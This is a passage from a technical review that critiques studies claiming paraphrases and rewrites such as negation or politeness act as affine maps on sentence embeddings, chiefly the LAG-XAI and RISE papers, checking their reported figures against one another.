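Lee and colleagues list only two papers that test the linear representation hypothesis statistically, the study by Guo and colleagues and *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* by Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024). Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues tested whether linear decoders could read attributes of photographs from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers. They compared the accuracies with the chance level of 50% and divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by 85 to correct for multiple comparisons. They also trained decoders on the raw images and on untrained networks. Most attributes were decodable from the trained classifiers. But some, such as whether a photograph was unusually dark or bright, were also decodable without training a classifier, so decoding them from the trained classifiers tells us little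 about what those classifiers learned.

Lee and colleagues point out that such tests can only reject a particular description of embeddings without linear structure, and cannot establish that the structure is linear. For paraphrases, rejecting the hypothesis that shuffled pairs fit equally well shows that the pairing matters, but a strongly curved map would pass the same test.

The test of linearity compares the affine map with the best non-linear predictor. A small dataset may not reveal a real difference between them, so the experimenter should choose a tolerance in advance, for example 0.02 of explained variance. Resampling whole topics gives a confidence interval for the non-linear predictor's advantage. If the entire interval is below the tolerance, the affine map is good enough for these sentences and this encoder, and if it is entirely above, a single affine map is not good enough.

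The table shows some possible outcomes, with invented values for explained variance on held-out topics. "Shrinkage + shift" is the map from undirected paraphrases with the mean displacement added.

| Identity | Shrinkage | Shrinkage + shift | Affine | Best non-linear | Ceiling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 | Supports a constant shift |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Supports an affine map that does more than shift |
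| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Refutes a single affine map |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 | Uninformative: independent wordings would give the same scores |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | Uninformative: the embeddings hardly move |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.70 | Uninformative: the fit failed, since the identity is itself an affine map |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.90 | Uninformative: the rewrites are consistent, but no predictor captures most of the movement |

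## A single affine map for Twitter paraphrases: the LAG-XAI study

The most ambitious published claim that paraphrasing is an affine map comes from *LAG-XAI* (short for "Lie Affine Geometry for Explainable AI"), which four researchers in Ukraine released in April 2026. A Lie group is a family of transformations that vary continuously, as rotations do. *LAG-XAI* treats paraphrasing as a continuous flow through the embedding space and describes its average effect with one map, x to Ax + t.

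They make four claims about this map:

- It reproduces about 80% of the encoder's ability to recognise paraphrases, which they call "linear transparency".
- It is nearly an isometry, meaning that it hardly changes distances.
- It rotates the space by a stable angle of 27.84 degrees.
- It includes a reflection, which they call "semantic chirality".

They also use the map to detect false statements by language models. Most of these claims fail when checked against the paper's own figures.

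### How the study fitted the map

The study uses the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. It fits the map to the 3,996 paraphrases in the PIT-2015 training set and tests it on the 4,727 development pairs.

*LAG-XAI* fits A by least squares with two penalties. The larger penalty pulls A towards the best orthogonal map. The smaller one, as printed, adds a multiple of ‖AJᵀ‖² to the error, where the rows of J are the three to five directions along which paraphrases differ most from their originals. This favours matrices that shrink vectors along these directions, although *LAG-XAI* says the penalty makes the map act mainly along them. The discrepancy hardly matters in practice, because the smaller penalty has a weight of at most 1 and the larger has a weight of at least 100.

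The study then splits the matrix A into a product RS, where R is orthogonal and S stretches or squeezes the space along perpendicular axes. It uses four descriptors: an angle for R, the average distance of A's singular values from 1 (the deformation), the length of t (the shift), and the sign of A's determinant, which is negative if the map includes a reflection. The study interprets the rotation as a change of syntax, the deformation as information gained or lost, and the shift as a change of tone or context.

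### Worse than leaving the vector alone

On the development pairs, the fitted map has an AUC of 0.7713, lower than plain cosine's 0.8405. In 100 comparisons between a paraphrase pair and a non-paraphrase pair, the fitted map would therefore rank the two in the wrong order about 23 times, and plain cosine about 16 times.

The figure of 80% comes from dividing the two margins above chance:

(0.7713 − 0.5) / (0.8405 − 0.5) ≈ 0.80

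Plain cosine and the fitted map's score both compare the same embeddings, after the encoder's non-linear layers have been applied. LAG-XAI nevertheless calls plain cosine the "non-linear baseline" and concludes that most of the encoder's logic is linear. As the paper notes, plain cosine is the score of the identity map, so the fitted map does worse than another affine map that leaves the vector unchanged. LAG-XAI attributes the gap to non-linear effects such as negation and idiom, but plain cosine has no non-linear component that the fitted map's score lacks.

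The ratio is also not a true share, since by the same formula the paper's maps reach 132% and 140% on their own training pairs. A score based on the number of shared words would also "capture 80%" if its AUC were 0.7713, even if it got quite different pairs wrong. To show that the map reproduces the encoder's judgments, one would have to compare the two scores pair by pair, for example by computing their correlation, and the study reports no such comparison.

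LAG-XAI argues that the drop in AUC confirms that A "genuinely models" the encoder's logic, since A evidently has an effect. But a random rotation would also lower the AUC, to about 0.5, because it would destroy the relation between a sentence and its paraphrase. The drop therefore doesn't show whether A models paraphrasing or only damages the embeddings.

Uncertainty in the data is unlikely to change the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the map's AUC runs from 0.762 to 0.780. This is probably too narrow because pairs share topics and original sentences, but the gap to plain cosine is about 15 standard errors. Xu and colleagues also count 585 development pairs as debatable. *LAG-XAI* treats these as non-paraphrases, and they make up 18% of that class. This probably lowers both AUCs, but both methods are scored on the same labels.

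The result doesn't refute the idea of an affine paraphrase map either, because doing worse than the identity only means that the fit failed. If the fit had instead heavily penalized departures from the identity, the AUC would probably have stayed near 0.84.

### Accuracy in exchange for interpretability

LAG-XAI presents the map as a way to examine an existing vector space, not to compete on accuracy, and accepts the lower AUC in exchange for an explanation. Cosine similarity gives one number for a pair of sentences, whereas LAG-XAI gives an angle, a deformation, a shift and an orientation.

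Such a trade can be reasonable. A bank might prefer a short list of rules to a neural network that predicts defaults slightly better, because its staff can follow the rules. Here, however, the affine map is both less accurate and more complicated than the identity, which has no parameters. The map also starts from finished vectors, so it doesn't explain how the encoder turns words into a vector, which is the part that is hard to understand.

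The trade could still be worthwhile if the descriptors explained something. But the global map can't explain individual paraphrases, because its angle, deformation, shift and orientation are the same for every pair. It would assign the same rotation to changing a sentence from active to passive as to replacing one word with a synonym.

*LAG-XAI* uses local maps for individual pairs and discusses four examples. One is a "chiral inversion", in which the local map has a negative determinant. *LAG-XAI* interprets this as a reversal of roles, such as a change from active to passive. But the example is a pair of tweets about the film *A Walk to Remember*, in which one person likes the film and another is crying over it. Neither tweet is passive, and no roles are reversed between them.

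Another example, the "isometric paraphrase", is supposed to show a pure change of syntax:

- Im rooting for Travis Travis family and Juan Martinez
- Thank God Juan is there for Travis

These sentences differ in much more than syntax. The map's error for them, ‖x′ − T(x)‖, is 1.202. Elsewhere the paper treats any error above 1.108 as a sign of a semantic anomaly, so it would flag its own example of a clean paraphrase. The angles don't help distinguish the examples, since all four lie between 88.80 and 89.88 degrees.

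The LAG-XAI study presents the link between rotation and syntax as a hypothesis. It proposes testing this against tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's. Until someone runs that test, the linguistic names given to the matrix's descriptors are guesses.

### Near-isometry comes from the penalty

LAG-XAI interprets the low deformation as evidence that paraphrasing preserves the amount of information in a sentence, but the heavy penalty keeps deformation low almost regardless of which pairs are used. The first four columns of this table are the paper's figures, and the last is the product of the first and the fourth.

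| Penalty | AUC | Angle | Deformation | Penalty × deformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7686 | 27.79° | 0.01005 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.7709 | 27.84° | 0.00235 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.7712 | 27.84° | 0.00121 | 1.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.7713 | 27.84° | 0.00025 | 1.25 |

The product barely changes while the penalty grows fiftyfold, so the deformation is roughly 1.2 divided by the penalty. With a penalty of 50,000, the deformation would presumably have been about 0.000025. The search never tried a penalty below 100, so it doesn't show how much the pairs alone would deform the space.

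The local maps fit the same pattern. *LAG-XAI* divides the training set into 15 topics, with an average of about 266 paraphrases each. With a fifteenth of the data and the same penalty, the pairs should have about a fifteenth as much influence, which would give a deformation of 0.000017. The four examples have deformations between 0.000004 and 0.000017. If their local maps are the topic maps, these values are tiny because so few pairs went into each fit.

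Two other pieces of evidence in the paper would look the same for any orthogonal matrix. LAG-XAI interprets the matrix's full rank as the absence of information loss. It also infers that the matrix contributes much more to paraphrasing than the translation does, because the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 27.7064, while the translation has length 0.3840. But every orthogonal matrix in 768 dimensions has full rank and a Frobenius norm of √768 ≈ 27.7128, including the identity, which leaves every embedding unchanged.

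The small difference between 27.7064 and 27.7128 is more interesting. The squared norm is the sum of the squared singular values, so their average size must be about 0.99977. The absolute value of the determinant, 0.836, is the product of the singular values and implies the same average, since 0.836 to the power of 1/768 is 0.99977. The singular values are thus 0.00023 below 1 on average, and their average distance from 1 is 0.00025, so nearly all the deformation is shrinkage. Regression to the mean would produce such shrinkage, and the penalty has suppressed almost all of it. The pairs had little influence on the deformation, but that influence suggests a shrinkage map rather than an isometry.

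LAG-XAI describes the shift t as a slight emotional or contextual adjustment of the tweets. The average displacement would be the relevant quantity, but t is not that average, and even the average partly reflects the order of the sentences in the file.

### An angle that conflicts with the reflection

*LAG-XAI* calculates the angle from the trace of R, the sum of its diagonal entries, with n = 768:

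θ = arccos((Tr(R) − n + 2) / 2)

The formula clips values to the range [−1, 1] before taking the arccosine. It works for a rotation in a single plane, whose trace is n − 2 + 2cos θ.

An orthogonal matrix with a negative determinant includes a reflection, so at least one of its eigenvalues is −1. The other 767 eigenvalues add at most 1 each to the trace, so Tr(R) is at most 766. The fraction is then zero or negative, and θ must be at least 90 degrees. For the same fitted matrix, the paper reports a determinant of −0.836 and an angle of 27.84 degrees. These two figures can't both be right under the printed formula. The "chiral inversion" example has the same problem, with a negative determinant and an angle of 88.80 degrees.

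An angle of 27.84 degrees is also hard to reconcile with what the map does. It would require R to have a trace of 767.77, so close to 768 that R would turn a typical embedding by only about 1.4 degrees. Together with the translation, this would move the embedding by about 0.41 at most. But on a second corpus, the map has an error of 1.10 for two nearly identical headlines whose embeddings are only 0.24 apart, so it must have moved the first headline's embedding by at least 0.86.

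Even without these conflicts, the formula would be a poor measure of rotation in 768 dimensions. For example, a map that rotates each of 384 mutually perpendicular planes by 6 degrees turns every embedding by 6 degrees. But its trace is 763.8, for which the formula gives the maximum of 180 degrees.

LAG-XAI calls 27.84 degrees a "geometric constant" because its standard deviation across the penalty settings is only 0.0219 degrees. But all these settings pull A towards the same orthogonal matrix, so we should expect a stable angle. Refitting the map to 60 resampled training sets also left the angle nearly unchanged. This is better evidence of stability, but it doesn't show that the angle is related to paraphrasing. Randomly re-paired tweets might give an equally stable angle, and the study didn't test this.

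The reflection also contradicts the idea of a continuous flow, because no flow of affine maps can end in one. A flow starts from the identity map, whose determinant is 1, and passes only through invertible maps. A reflection has a negative determinant, so the determinant would have to cross zero along the way, and a map with determinant zero isn't invertible.

A more ordinary explanation for the negative sign is noise, which can determine whether the best orthogonal map includes a reflection. This would be easy to check by counting how often the determinant is negative in the 60 resampled fits, but the paper reports only the angle, deformation and AUC for those fits.

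### Seen pairs, new pairs and a second corpus

To find out whether each topic needs its own map, the authors compared the global map with the 15 topic maps. These are the AUCs:

| Map | Training pairs | Development pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One global map | 0.9500 | 0.7713 |
| Topic maps | 0.9778 | 0.5869 |

LAG-XAI describes the fall from 0.9778 to 0.5869 as classic overfitting, which seems right. But the global map's score also falls, by 0.18. Because the split is random, plain cosine should score about 0.84 on both training and development pairs. The global map scores about 0.11 higher than that on training pairs and 0.07 lower on development pairs. It has fitted individual training pairs closely enough to make its predictions for other pairs worse.

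The LAG-XAI study concludes from the global map's advantage over the topic maps that paraphrasing follows the same law throughout the space. The number of pairs is a simpler explanation, since the global map was fitted to about 15 times as many as the average topic map. A fair comparison would fit a global map to 266 paraphrases drawn at random from all topics. If its AUC also fell to about 0.59, the difference would be due to the number of pairs, not the topics. The study also doesn't use the later test set of PIT-2015, which would have tested both kinds of map on new topics.

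The evidence from outside PIT-2015 comes from the Twitter URL Corpus. The authors planned to calculate the AUC there too, but the results section gives case studies instead. Its main figure is an average angle of 35.03 degrees, compared with 44.16 degrees for the paraphrases in PIT-2015. These are angles between the embeddings of the two sentences in a pair, calculated without the map, so they don't support the authors' conclusion that the map captures something general. They show that the encoder places the pairs in the Twitter URL Corpus closer together.

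The discussion cites 27.84 degrees "for Twitter" and 35.03 degrees "for news" as evidence of a stable angle. But the first figure describes a matrix and the second describes pairs of sentences, a distinction the paper later calls crucial.

For three pairs from this corpus, the paper gives both the angle θ between the two sentence embeddings and the map's error. The embeddings have length one, so the distance between them is 2 sin(θ/2), which is the error of the identity map.

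| Subject of the two tweets | Angle | Error of the identity | Error of the fitted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wealth of the world's eight richest people | 13.62° | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| The Chicago Cubs' visit to President Obama | 42.08° | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| A drug-resistant superbug | 45.21° | 0.77 | 1.27 |

For all three pairs, the map's prediction is worse than the original embedding, and its squared errors add up to 3.2 times those of the identity. Three hand-picked pairs can't establish an average, but they are the only pairs from the second corpus for which the paper lists errors. LAG-XAI uses the first pair to show that its method can detect copies made by bots. The method detects this copy by its small angle, which is equivalent to using plain cosine similarity.

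### False answers as failed paraphrases

LAG-XAI also uses the map to test for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. It argues that if the map describes how paraphrases behave, a false answer should have an unusually large error. The test used 1,000 items from HaluEval, a collection of questions for which ChatGPT wrote false answers. For each item, the study applied the map to the correct answer and measured the distance from the result to the false one. A cutoff of 1.108, the error that 10% of the paraphrased tweets in PIT-2015 exceed, flagged 953 of the 1,000 false answers.

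The test contains no correct answers that the method could have flagged by mistake. The reported false-positive rate of 10% comes from the tweets used to set the cutoff, and the authors applied it to HaluEval. They assumed 1,000 legitimate answers, 100 of them flagged, to get a precision of 953/1,053 = 90.5%. Measuring the false-positive rate on HaluEval would require a second correct answer to each question. For example, when the listed answer is "High Green", the method should accept "The band formed in High Green, a suburb of Sheffield".

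Plain cosine similarity might well reject the false answers. The paper lists the five most extreme cases, whose correct answers are "yes", "High Green", "no", "Genting Group" and "the Desert Fox". The false answers are all full sentences. The paper describes the listed angles, which are between 85 and 92 degrees, as typical and treats them as a sign that the topic has stayed the same. But an angle of 90 degrees between two embeddings means a cosine of zero. That is twice the average angle for paraphrased tweets, so plain cosine would flag all five. In one case the correct answer is "no" and the flagged sentence states that two plants "are not related", so the two answers might agree, depending on the question.

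An independent measurement with the same encoder suggests that these cases are not exceptional. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) sampled 500 items from HaluEval and found an average cosine of 0.104 between the correct answer and the false one, which corresponds to a distance of 1.34, well above 1.108, without any map. Response length alone is also a powerful signal for detecting hallucinations, according to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which reports that hallucinated answers tend to be longer in HaluEval too.

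The method would be much worse at detecting false answers that resemble correct ones. Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and kept the lengths of correct and false answers within 20% of each other. With the same encoder, the average cosine between correct and false answers was 0.766, or 0.888 when a language model wrote the false ones. Paraphrased tweets averaged an angle of 44.16 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.717. These false answers are thus closer to the correct ones than a typical tweet is to its paraphrase, so a distance cutoff based on tweets would probably accept most of them. One person wrote all the human answers, so the exact figures may not generalise.

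False-positive rates on HaluEval can also be far above 10%. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) compared answers with the source text by embedding similarity. With the cutoff set to catch about 95% of the false answers, this method also flagged every correct one. *LAG-XAI* makes a different comparison, so the rate doesn't carry over, but the result shows why the false-positive rate has to be measured on the data in question.

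The check also faces a practical obstacle because it needs the correct answer as its starting point. Anyone who has that answer can usually see whether another answer contradicts it. LAG-XAI suggests using a retrieved document as the reference in future, but doesn't test this.

### Limits that the authors concede

The authors acknowledge that an affine map is only a first approximation. They expect it to work for moderate rewrites but not for long texts or for condensing a paragraph into a sentence. They suggest trying local maps, piecewise-affine maps and higher-order terms. Their topic maps show that local maps would need many more pairs, or a penalty that keeps them close to a better global map. One of the four authors has since tried higher-order terms in *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (Bedratyuk, 2026), which fits quadratic and cubic models alongside affine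 ones to clouds of related sentences.

LAG-XAI also concedes that its method takes little more than terminology from Lie group theory. The method uses principal components and an orthogonal fit because, according to the paper, the proper calculations are too difficult in 768 dimensions.

All the results come from one encoder and English text. LAG-XAI proposes repeating the study on embeddings from large language models such as LLaMA-3 or Mistral. It also predicts that languages with freer word order, such as Ukrainian, will need a more complicated rotation, and suggests that the constant angle might split into several. This prediction assumes that the rotation encodes word order, the part of the paper's interpretation that remains untested.

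## Rewrites of one kind: negation, conditionality and politeness

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a directed rewrite, such as making a request polite, should shift the embedding in the same direction whatever the sentence is about. The hypothesis gives no reason to expect one map for all paraphrases. Two studies tested predictions about directed rewrites, one on small edits and the other on negation, conditionality and politeness. Both found regularities, but some of these would appear in any encoder where adding the same word to two sentences moves both embeddings the same way.

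### Sentences that differ by a small edit

Barančíková and Bojar (2019), in *In Search for Linear Relations in Sentence Embedding Spaces*, looked for minimally different sentence pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets that label whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Their program put X in place of the longest stretch of words that two sentences share and Y in place of the next longest, leaving only the edit. For example, many pairs have the form "X man Y" and "X woman Y", and others drop "two" from the beginning. They kept the 60 edits that had at least 20 pairs each, about 4,200 pairs in total.

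If an edit shifts every sentence by the same vector, its displacements should form a tight cluster. Barančíková and Bojar clustered the displacements without using the edit labels. They then compared the clusters with the edits using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Of seven encoders, a version of InferSent scored highest with 0.58, followed by ELMo with 0.55 and LASER with 0.48. BERT, another version of InferSent and two versions of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.21 and 0.33.

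They also tried adding, multiplying and dividing the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate. These operations averaged at most 0.04, compared with 0.39 for subtraction. But we shouldn't expect sums to cluster by edit, because if an edit adds a vector a, the sum of the two embeddings is 2f(s) + a, which depends mostly on the sentence. Division does test an alternative to adding a vector, a linear map that multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, but the ratios become unstable when a coordinate is close to zero. They didn't test rotations.

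Barančíková and Bojar warn that their ELMo results may reflect words more than sentences. They averaged ELMo's word vectors, and most of the edits change a single word, so the displacement may be little more than the difference between two word vectors. InferSent and LASER take the largest value in each coordinate instead, so averaging can't explain their scores. But a swapped word might still change the same coordinates in many sentences.

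With ELMo, the most scattered displacements came from changing word order and from adding or removing punctuation, the edits closest to paraphrase because they change the meaning least. Some edits that change the meaning more, such as replacing a person with a dog or introducing a bad mood, formed tight clusters. One reason may be that changing word order isn't a single operation, since a different phrase moves each time.

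### Averaging displacements on the sphere

RISE, which Freenor and Alvarez introduced in October 2025, tests larger rewrites. It rotates each neutral sentence's embedding to a common reference direction, averages the rotated displacements to the rewrites, and applies this average to new sentences. The score is the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual embeddings of rewrites held out from training.

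The main dataset covers English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. Freenor and Alvarez used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to produce 1,000 pairs per language for each of the three rewrites. They specified how to make each rewrite, for instance whether to negate an English sentence with a particle, an auxiliary verb or an affix. They embedded the sentences with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's bge-m3 and Google's mBERT. They then tested the displacement learned in each language on all seven.

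Averaged over encoders and language pairs, the cosine was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. Politeness also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 0.060 compared with 0.038 for conditionality, yet it is the closest of the three to paraphrase. It normally preserves the meaning, whereas negation reverses a statement and "if the shop is open" no longer asserts that the shop is open. However, the cosine also depends on how far each rewrite moves the embedding, so the ranking does not show which rewrite is closest to a constant shift.

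### What a cosine of 0.97 leaves open

Freenor and Alvarez do not report an identity baseline, which matters because RISE is close to the identity when the displacements share no common direction. If 800 displacements of equal length pointed in random directions, their average would be only about 3.5% as long as each one. RISE would then return almost the original embedding, and its score would be close to the cosine between the original and the rewrite.

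The original and target sentences may already have a very high cosine on BLiMP, an English dataset that pairs a grammatical sentence with a minimally different ungrammatical one, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". RISE's predictions have a cosine of 0.97 with their targets there, which corresponds to a squared distance of 0.06. RISE would therefore explain 70% of the squared displacement if the cosine between the two sentences were 0.90, 40% if it were 0.95, and none if it were 0.97.

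The scores for the three rewrites are just as hard to interpret. The average of 0.788 for negation would mean that 47% of the displacement was explained if neutral and negated sentences had a cosine of 0.60, but only 15% if the cosine were 0.75.

Freenor and Alvarez instead compare RISE with random displacements of the same length. This baseline is easier to beat than the identity, because moving an embedding in a random direction usually takes it further from the target. Beating it shows that the learned direction is better than a random one, but not that applying RISE is better than leaving the embedding unchanged.

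The comparison also appears to divide two different kinds of score by the same random baseline. For negation with text-embedding-3-large, the English displacement scores 5.1 times the baseline on English and 19.6 times on Spanish. Freenor and Alvarez conclude that transfer to another language often works better than staying within one. But the Spanish ratio corresponds to a score of 0.81 (19.6 times the random score of 0.0412), which looks like an ordinary cosine. The English ratio uses a "normalized improvement" of 0.210, which the paper never defines. For the same encoder, another table gives an average ratio of 20.6 for negation within one language, slightly higher than the Spanish ratio.

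### Transfer between languages

Transfer between languages could be good evidence for a shared meaning direction, because English often negates with "not" while Japanese changes the verb. Elsewhere in the paper, using ordinary cosines, Freenor and Alvarez find that displacements keep 77–95% of their performance in other languages, but a useless displacement can also keep much of its performance.

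Suppose neutral and negated sentences have a cosine of 0.75, and the average displacement between them has length 0.4 radians. Applying this displacement in its own language raises the cosine to about 0.83. In another language, an equally long displacement in an unrelated direction would lower the cosine to 0.69. That is still 83% of the score in the first language, even though it is below the 0.75 obtained with no displacement.

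Freenor and Alvarez also average the rotated rewrites in each language. For negation, the cosines between the languages' averages are above 0.95. This, too, can happen without a shared displacement. The rotation sends every neutral sentence to the same reference direction, so rewrites close to their originals end up near that direction. If their remaining displacements were random, they would largely cancel out in the averages, and the cosines would be near 1. Comparing the average displacements themselves would be more informative.

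Freenor and Alvarez also tested transfer between encoders. They learned displacements with text-embedding-3-large, mapped them into bge-m3's space and applied them to bge-m3's own embeddings. English scored 0.80–0.82, most other languages 0.70–0.75 and Zulu 0.63–0.66, and the languages ranked much the same for all three rewrites. Here too, the identity map could produce this pattern if bge-m3 placed English sentences closer to their rewrites than it placed Zulu sentences to theirs.

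### The rotation adds little to the shift

Freenor and Alvarez added two baselines in response to reviewers. The mean difference baseline averages displacements on the sphere without RISE's rotation to a common reference, and the Procrustes baseline fits a single orthogonal map for all sentences. They tested the methods on BLiMP, on SICK (English sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral) and on transfer between languages.

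| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Procrustes | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

RISE and the mean difference perform almost equally well, so most of what RISE captures is an average shift. This result fits the linear representation hypothesis better than readers might expect from the revised paper's title, *Steering Embedding Models with Geometric Rotation*.

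Freenor and Alvarez interpret the results as showing that methods that keep embeddings on the sphere have an advantage over linear ones. But Procrustes fits an orthogonal map, which also keeps every embedding on the sphere, so comparing against it does not test that difference. Its poor transfer is more likely due to its number of parameters. An orthogonal map in 3,072 dimensions has about 4.7 million, and 800 training pairs cover at most 800 of those dimensions. The fitted rotation is arbitrary in the others.

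Procrustes scores highest on BLiMP. Its squared error is about a third of RISE's, so it captures something that an average shift misses. But BLiMP's sentences come from templates with a limited vocabulary, so a flexible map may have learned the words that appear in both training and testing.

Another table in the paper gives different RISE scores for the same two datasets:

| Encoder | BLiMP | SICK |
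|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.929 | 0.623 |
| bge-m3 | 0.956 | 0.631 |
| mBERT | 0.961 | 0.736 |
| Average | 0.949 | 0.663 |

No encoder scores as high as the 0.97 or 0.84 reported in the comparison with the baselines, so those figures can't be averages of the encoders' scores. The two experiments may have used different pairs or settings. On SICK, the encoders' average is about 0.18 lower than the figure in the comparison, a much larger gap than the 0.01 by which RISE beats the mean difference.

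The second table also shows why a high cosine does not necessarily mean that a model represents the rewrite well. mBERT scores highest on both datasets, although it is the only one of the three models not trained to produce sentence embeddings. Its embeddings may simply have high cosines with one another, whatever the sentences.

One experiment does suggest that the rotation helps. Freenor and Alvarez trained negation classifiers on embeddings that RISE or the mean difference had transformed, then tested them on 1,919 new English sentences. These were generated to the same specifications as the main dataset, and about half were negated. Accuracy was 93.0% with RISE and 87.2% with the mean difference. The identity could not be used to train such a classifier, because each "negated" training sentence would have the same embedding as its neutral original. The learned displacement therefore points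 towards negated sentences, but as with any probe, good classification doesn't show that the displacement predicts the rest of the embedding correctly.

### A meaning or a word?

Even an encoder that merely averaged fixed word vectors would pass part of this test. Suppose a sentence has n tokens with average vector m, and we insert "not", whose vector is v. The new average is

(nm + v)/(n + 1)

After scaling to unit norm, this is the same as adding v/n to m and rescaling. The insertion therefore shifts every sentence in the direction of v, by an amount that depends only on the sentence's number of tokens. The English neutral sentences in the RISE data have 3 to 12 tokens, so the size of the shift could vary by a factor of four.

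Freenor and Alvarez give a similar explanation. They say text-embedding-3-large averages token vectors, so changing a few tokens produces a small, coherent shift in the embedding that depends little on the rest of the sentence. Real encoders adjust each token's vector to its context, which could strengthen or weaken this effect.

Averaging also preserves some kinds of information better than others. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) breaks token vectors into 64 learned components and finds that a few of them dominate the sentence average. A rewrite that mainly changes the weaker components may barely move the embedding, even if the change is easy to detect in the token vectors.

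One could separate the meaning of negation from the word "not" by learning the displacement from pairs that use "not" and testing it on pairs such as "The plan is possible" and "The plan is impossible". If sentence embeddings were averages of fixed word vectors, there would be no reason to expect the displacement to transfer unless the vector for "impossible" minus the vector for "possible" happened to resemble the vector for "not". The RISE dataset includes both kinds of negation, so this test would only require splitting the data differently.

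Grammatical changes to words seem more regular than changes to their meaning. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) fitted linear approximations to related and unrelated word pairs in GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Inflection and derivation were almost perfectly linear. Errors were much higher for relations of word meaning and for encyclopedic facts, especially where one word has several correct partners. Similarly, one sentence can have several polite rewrites.

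### Why commuting is weak evidence

Freenor and Alvarez prove that two RISE rewrites approximately commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives nearly the same embedding. For small average displacements of lengths a and b, the two results differ by at most a constant times ab. They call this "strong evidence" for the linear representation hypothesis, because vector addition also commutes.

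But almost any pair of small, smooth displacements has this property. Let one operation take x to x + εu(x) and another take x to x + δv(x), where u and v are smooth functions and ε and δ are small. Applying the first and then the second gives

x + εu(x) + δv(x + εu(x)) ≈ x + εu(x) + δv(x) + εδ J_v(x)u(x)

where J_v is the matrix of derivatives of v. The other order gives the same first three terms, so the difference is about εδ(J_v u − J_u v). Nothing here depends on language or embeddings. The displacements could even point in a completely different direction for each sentence, provided they change smoothly.

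Rotations of a globe also generally don't commute, but small ones nearly do. If we turn a globe by 10 degrees about each of two perpendicular axes, switching the order changes where a point ends up by at most about 1.7 degrees. With 90-degree turns, the difference can be 90 degrees.

The displacements of real rewrites may be too large for the theorem to be very useful. If two displacements each have length 0.5 radians, their product ab is 0.25, so changing the order could have an effect half as large as either displacement.

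Testing whether rewrites commute would require sentences with two changes, such as a polite negated request, but each rewrite in the RISE dataset makes only one. Rewrites also should not always commute perfectly, because their order can affect the meaning. Starting from "The shop is open", negating first might lead to "If the shop is not open, call me", while negating last might give "If the shop is open, don't call me". These sentences differ in meaning, so an encoder should place them apart.

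### Directions for topics and categories

Tehenan finds the direction of a feature without rewrite pairs, by averaging the embeddings of sentences that have the feature and scaling the average to length one. This is the best estimate of the feature's central direction if the embeddings follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for points on a sphere.

He tests four encoders, including all-mpnet-base-v2, the one in *LAG-XAI*. One dataset has sets of sentences that differ only in how general one word is, such as "The corgi is running" and "The dog is running". With all-mpnet-base-v2, the sentence with the specific word was most similar to one with a more general word in 67% of cases for mammals, but only 49% for words about cognition.

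The second dataset contains questions in six broad categories, such as locations and numbers, and in finer subcategories. Tehenan represented each category by three average directions and assigned each new question to the category with the nearest direction. This classified 79.2% of questions correctly by broad category and 71.4% by subcategory, compared with 88.5% and 71.2% for a trained linear probe. Averages may do worse than the probe on the broad categories because those contain more varied questions.

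These results support the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that encoders represent some features as directions. They don't test whether the same shift works across sentences. Tehenan suggests that the difference between the directions for "dog" and "puppy" could carry over to other contexts, but he doesn't add it to the embeddings of new sentences and check the results. Also, when embeddings lie in a narrow cone, every average points mostly along the overall mean, so one should subtract that mean before comparing directions.

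The two approaches are connected for paired data because, before any rescaling, the average embedding of polite requests minus that of their plain versions equals the average displacement. But separating polite sentences from plain ones would still not be enough to establish claim (b).

### Politeness and other changes of style

Freenor and Alvarez attribute the variability of politeness to differences between cultures. It may also come from mixing several kinds of rewrite. Their English instructions include modal conditionals ("Could you..."), hedging, idioms and avoiding taboo words. These changes probably move an embedding in different directions.

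Suppose k politeness strategies are equally common and each adds its own fixed vector. If these vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, their average explains only 1/k of the squared displacement. With four strategies, one politeness vector would explain 25%, even though each strategy was a perfect translation. Fitting a separate displacement for each strategy would distinguish this case from one in which politeness has no regular effect. In the first case, each strategy would be a directed rewrite, and "politeness" would be a label for several of them.

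Formality needs the same care, because a writer can make a sentence more formal by choosing rarer words, avoiding contractions or removing slang. We would learn little about formality in general from a vector that works only for contractions. A general formality vector should also work on sentence pairs that use a method absent from the training data.

Changing active sentences to passive is a more uniform rewrite, but it usually adds "was" and "by", so a direction that seems to encode voice might only reflect those words. "The dog was sleeping by the door" is a useful control because it contains both words but is active. If such sentences lie as far along the learned direction as "The dog was bitten by the cat", the direction probably reflects the added words rather than the passive voice.

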